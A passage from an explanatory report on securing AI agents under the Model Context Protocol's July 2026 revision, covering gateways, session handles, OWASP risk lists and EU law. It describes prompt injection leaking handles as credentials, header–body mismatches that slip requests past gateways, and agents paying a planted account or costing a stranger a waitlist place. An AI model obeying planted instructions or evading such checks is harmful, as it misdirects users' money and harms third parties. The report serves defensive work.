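The same guidance says organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Yet it opens by saying, without giving figures, that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support "mission-critical capabilities". Its conclusion is milder than its introduction, and tells organisations to begin with low-risk tasks and deploy agents in steps.

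The NSA helped write that guidance, but its own sheet on MCP, from the same month, explains how to separate tools that handle health records, financial information and national security information. The sheet also recommends a local MCP server for private data. Only organisations that use agents for sensitive work would need this advice.

Evidence from the second half of 2026 suggests that many organisations do use agents for more than low-risk work, though it doesn't show how many. In Model Context Protocol's *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (2026), an employee of Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, says agents now make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries. Many of those queries may be harmless, but a Supabase employee welcomes the revision because the company's database tools will be able to ask the user before running a query that would delete data.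 Both statements are endorsements in a product announcement, so they are examples rather than a measure of typical use.

The advice also depends on an organisation being able to recognise a low-risk task in advance. Booking a gym class seems low-risk, but the assistant made a stranger lose their place on a waitlist. The guidance partly addresses this by recommending controls that stop an agent from moving on its own from low-risk work to something riskier, and these controls matter more than how the original task was classified.

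### Checks in every server or a shared gateway

A company can rely on each server to make its own checks, or it can send all requests through a gateway, a program between the agents and the servers that can allow or refuse each request and record it.

A gateway is most useful when a company uses many servers. Suppose it has 20, and each independently has a 5% chance of lacking a necessary check. The chance that at least one lacks it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A gateway can apply the check to all 20.

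However, the gateway is also a single point of failure. A mistake in its rules affects all 20. If it works 99.9% of the time, the agents can't use any of the tools behind it for about nine hours a year. An attacker who takes control of it could approve any request and steal any access tokens it holds.

The July revision made gateways easier to build by adding headers that name the operation and the tool. Cloudflare's *The next generation of MCP* explains that a gateway previously had to read a message's body to learn which operation it requested. But the tool's name isn't enough for many decisions. The traveller's €940 payment to the airline and the €890 payment to the planted account would have the same tool name, so the gateway would still have to read the payee.

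A request's headers also may not match its body. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, in *The New MCP Specification*, warn that an attacker could use this mismatch to get a request past a gateway. For example, the gateway might approve a search named in the header while the server carries out a payment named in the body. According to Model Context Protocol's *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification Release Candidate* (2026), servers reject mismatched requests, but this protects only companies whose servers follow the rule. Developers can also copy a tool's inputs into headers so that a gateway can check them without reading the body, but any password or personal detail in those inputs then becomes visible to every proxy and logging system on the way.

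The NSA considers security proxies that understand MCP to be immature and advises caution with them, especially for sensitive data. These proxies inspect only the traffic that goes through them, so they offer no protection against a server that an employee connects to directly. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a common pattern in large companies, in which developers connect a dozen servers to their coding agents before the team in charge of the company's systems can ask about them.

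The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend checking each request against policy centrally, but warn against relying on any single mechanism. A gateway suits company-wide rules, such as which employees may use which servers. The server must make checks that need its own records, such as whose place on a waitlist a request would cancel.

### Did the July revision shift the burden to developers?

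Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the July revision moves enforcement from the protocol to developers and the machines where agents run. Zavodchik and colleagues go further, saying that critical security boundaries are now "entirely up to the developers". Their main example is that sessions have been replaced with handles, which are identifiers that servers now issue themselves, such as a basket ID.

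The maintainers removed sessions mainly for reliability and scale. With sessions, a client often had to keep returning to the same copy of a server, or all the copies had to share a store of session data. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed sessions, adds that they never had an agreed meaning. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop programs kept one for as long as they were running. A shopping basket stored in a session could therefore disappear before the next call or turn up in every conversation.

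Sessions also made agents fetch tool lists more often than necessary, because each session could have a different list. If an agent's 50 sub-agents each used the same 10 servers, they might have needed 500 requests for lists. Without sessions, the sub-agents can share 10 lists.

Confusion over sessions was also a security problem. The Agentic AI Foundation describes how two conversations could end up sharing data through the same server, so instructions in one influenced the other.

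Developers already had to do much of the work of protecting session data, which the critics assume the protocol used to do. Descope's *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity* points out that the old guidance told servers to store session data under both the verified user's ID and the session ID. The new guidance for handles is almost the same. According to Alexander, MCP's own Python development kit looked up sessions by session ID alone, without checking that the request came from the same user, so another signed-in user could gain access with a stolen ID.

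Few servers seem to have made much use of sessions. Alexander reports an automated survey of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source servers, in which 90% did not use the session ID in their own code, 2.5% stored application data under it, and 0.5% used it in connection with sign-in. An AI model classified the servers, and the sample included no private ones, so the figures are approximate.

Some work did move to developers. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, acknowledges that the design "puts more responsibility on tool authors". Descope gives the example of an identifier that the protocol used to supply when a server sent a user to another company's sign-in page. Some developers also used this identifier to detect forged responses. The revision removed it, so those developers now have to create and check their own.

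Handles are also easier to overlook. Descope notes that a basket ID looks like a business record rather than a credential, so a developer may never consider what an attacker could do with it. Handles also appear in places where session IDs did not, such as chat logs and the prompts of sub-agents.

Kale writes that a handle exposed through prompt injection is a valid credential. This is true on a server without sign-in, which has nothing else to check. About two in five of the servers that Zhou and colleagues found had no sign-in. For these servers, Alexander recommends handles with a limited lifetime and at least 128 bits of secure randomness, which makes them practically impossible to guess. Somebody who copies such a handle can still use it until it expires. On a server with sign-in, the handle alone shouldn't be enough, because Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids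 such servers from treating possession of a handle as authentication.

Other duties moved into the protocol, including the issuer check during sign-in and the limit on when a server may prompt the user, which was previously only a recommendation. Zavodchik and colleagues themselves list unexpected prompts and session hijacking among the risks that the revision reduced. "Entirely" is therefore an exaggeration, and it comes from a company that sells protection for MCP. Developers got some new work, but their most important duty, checking that stored data belongs to the caller, already existed.

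### What the OWASP lists cover

OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of software security risks, has one list for agents and another for MCP. More than 100 experts contributed to the first, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) published in December 2025. The OWASP list for MCP is still a beta version in pilot testing. Some entries fit several stages, but they can be sorted roughly like this:

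| Stage | Agentic applications | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Finding tools | Supply chain vulnerabilities | Tool poisoning; supply chain attacks; unapproved "shadow" servers |
| Proving identity | Identity and privilege abuse | Exposed tokens and secrets; growing permissions; weak authentication and authorization |
| Carrying out the task | Goal hijacking; tool misuse; unexpected code execution; memory and context poisoning | Command injection; prompt injection; sharing too much context |
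| Communicating with other agents | Insecure communication between agents | No separate entry |
| Several stages | Cascading failures; misplaced human trust; rogue agents | Missing logs and monitoring |

The MCP list gives more detail on tools and sign-in, and only it has a separate entry for missing logs. A company whose agents work with other companies' agents also needs the agentic list. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* observes that many of the agentic risks arise when an agent can treat untrusted content as instructions, combine tools and act with delegated identity. These risks span more than one stage of an agent's operation.

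Neither list is enough to determine who should act. Weak authentication, for example, may be the fault of a publisher that doesn't check tokens, or of an organisation that puts an internal server on the internet.

### What the law requires

A company has no legal duty to follow the NSA's sheet, the Five Eyes guidance or the OWASP lists unless a contract or a regulator requires it to. Two EU laws do impose duties, but neither has a separate category for AI agents.

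The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours of learning about them. The main duties start on 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will have to assess security risks, ship products with secure default settings and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period.

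The Act would cover a travel assistant sold as a desktop program. It generally exempts free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, so it usually would not cover a hobbyist's MCP server. It covers a remote service only if the service is the manufacturer's responsibility and the product needs it to work. The Act therefore probably would not cover the airline's MCP server when another company's assistant connects to it.

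Under the EU AI Act, security duties depend largely on what a system is for. An agent that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit can count as high-risk. If it does, its provider must build in logging, human oversight and protection against attacks, and the organisation using it must assign people to oversee it. These duties would not normally apply to an agent that books holidays.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most duties for high-risk AI systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

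Singapore published a governance framework specifically for agents in January 2026, but it is voluntary.
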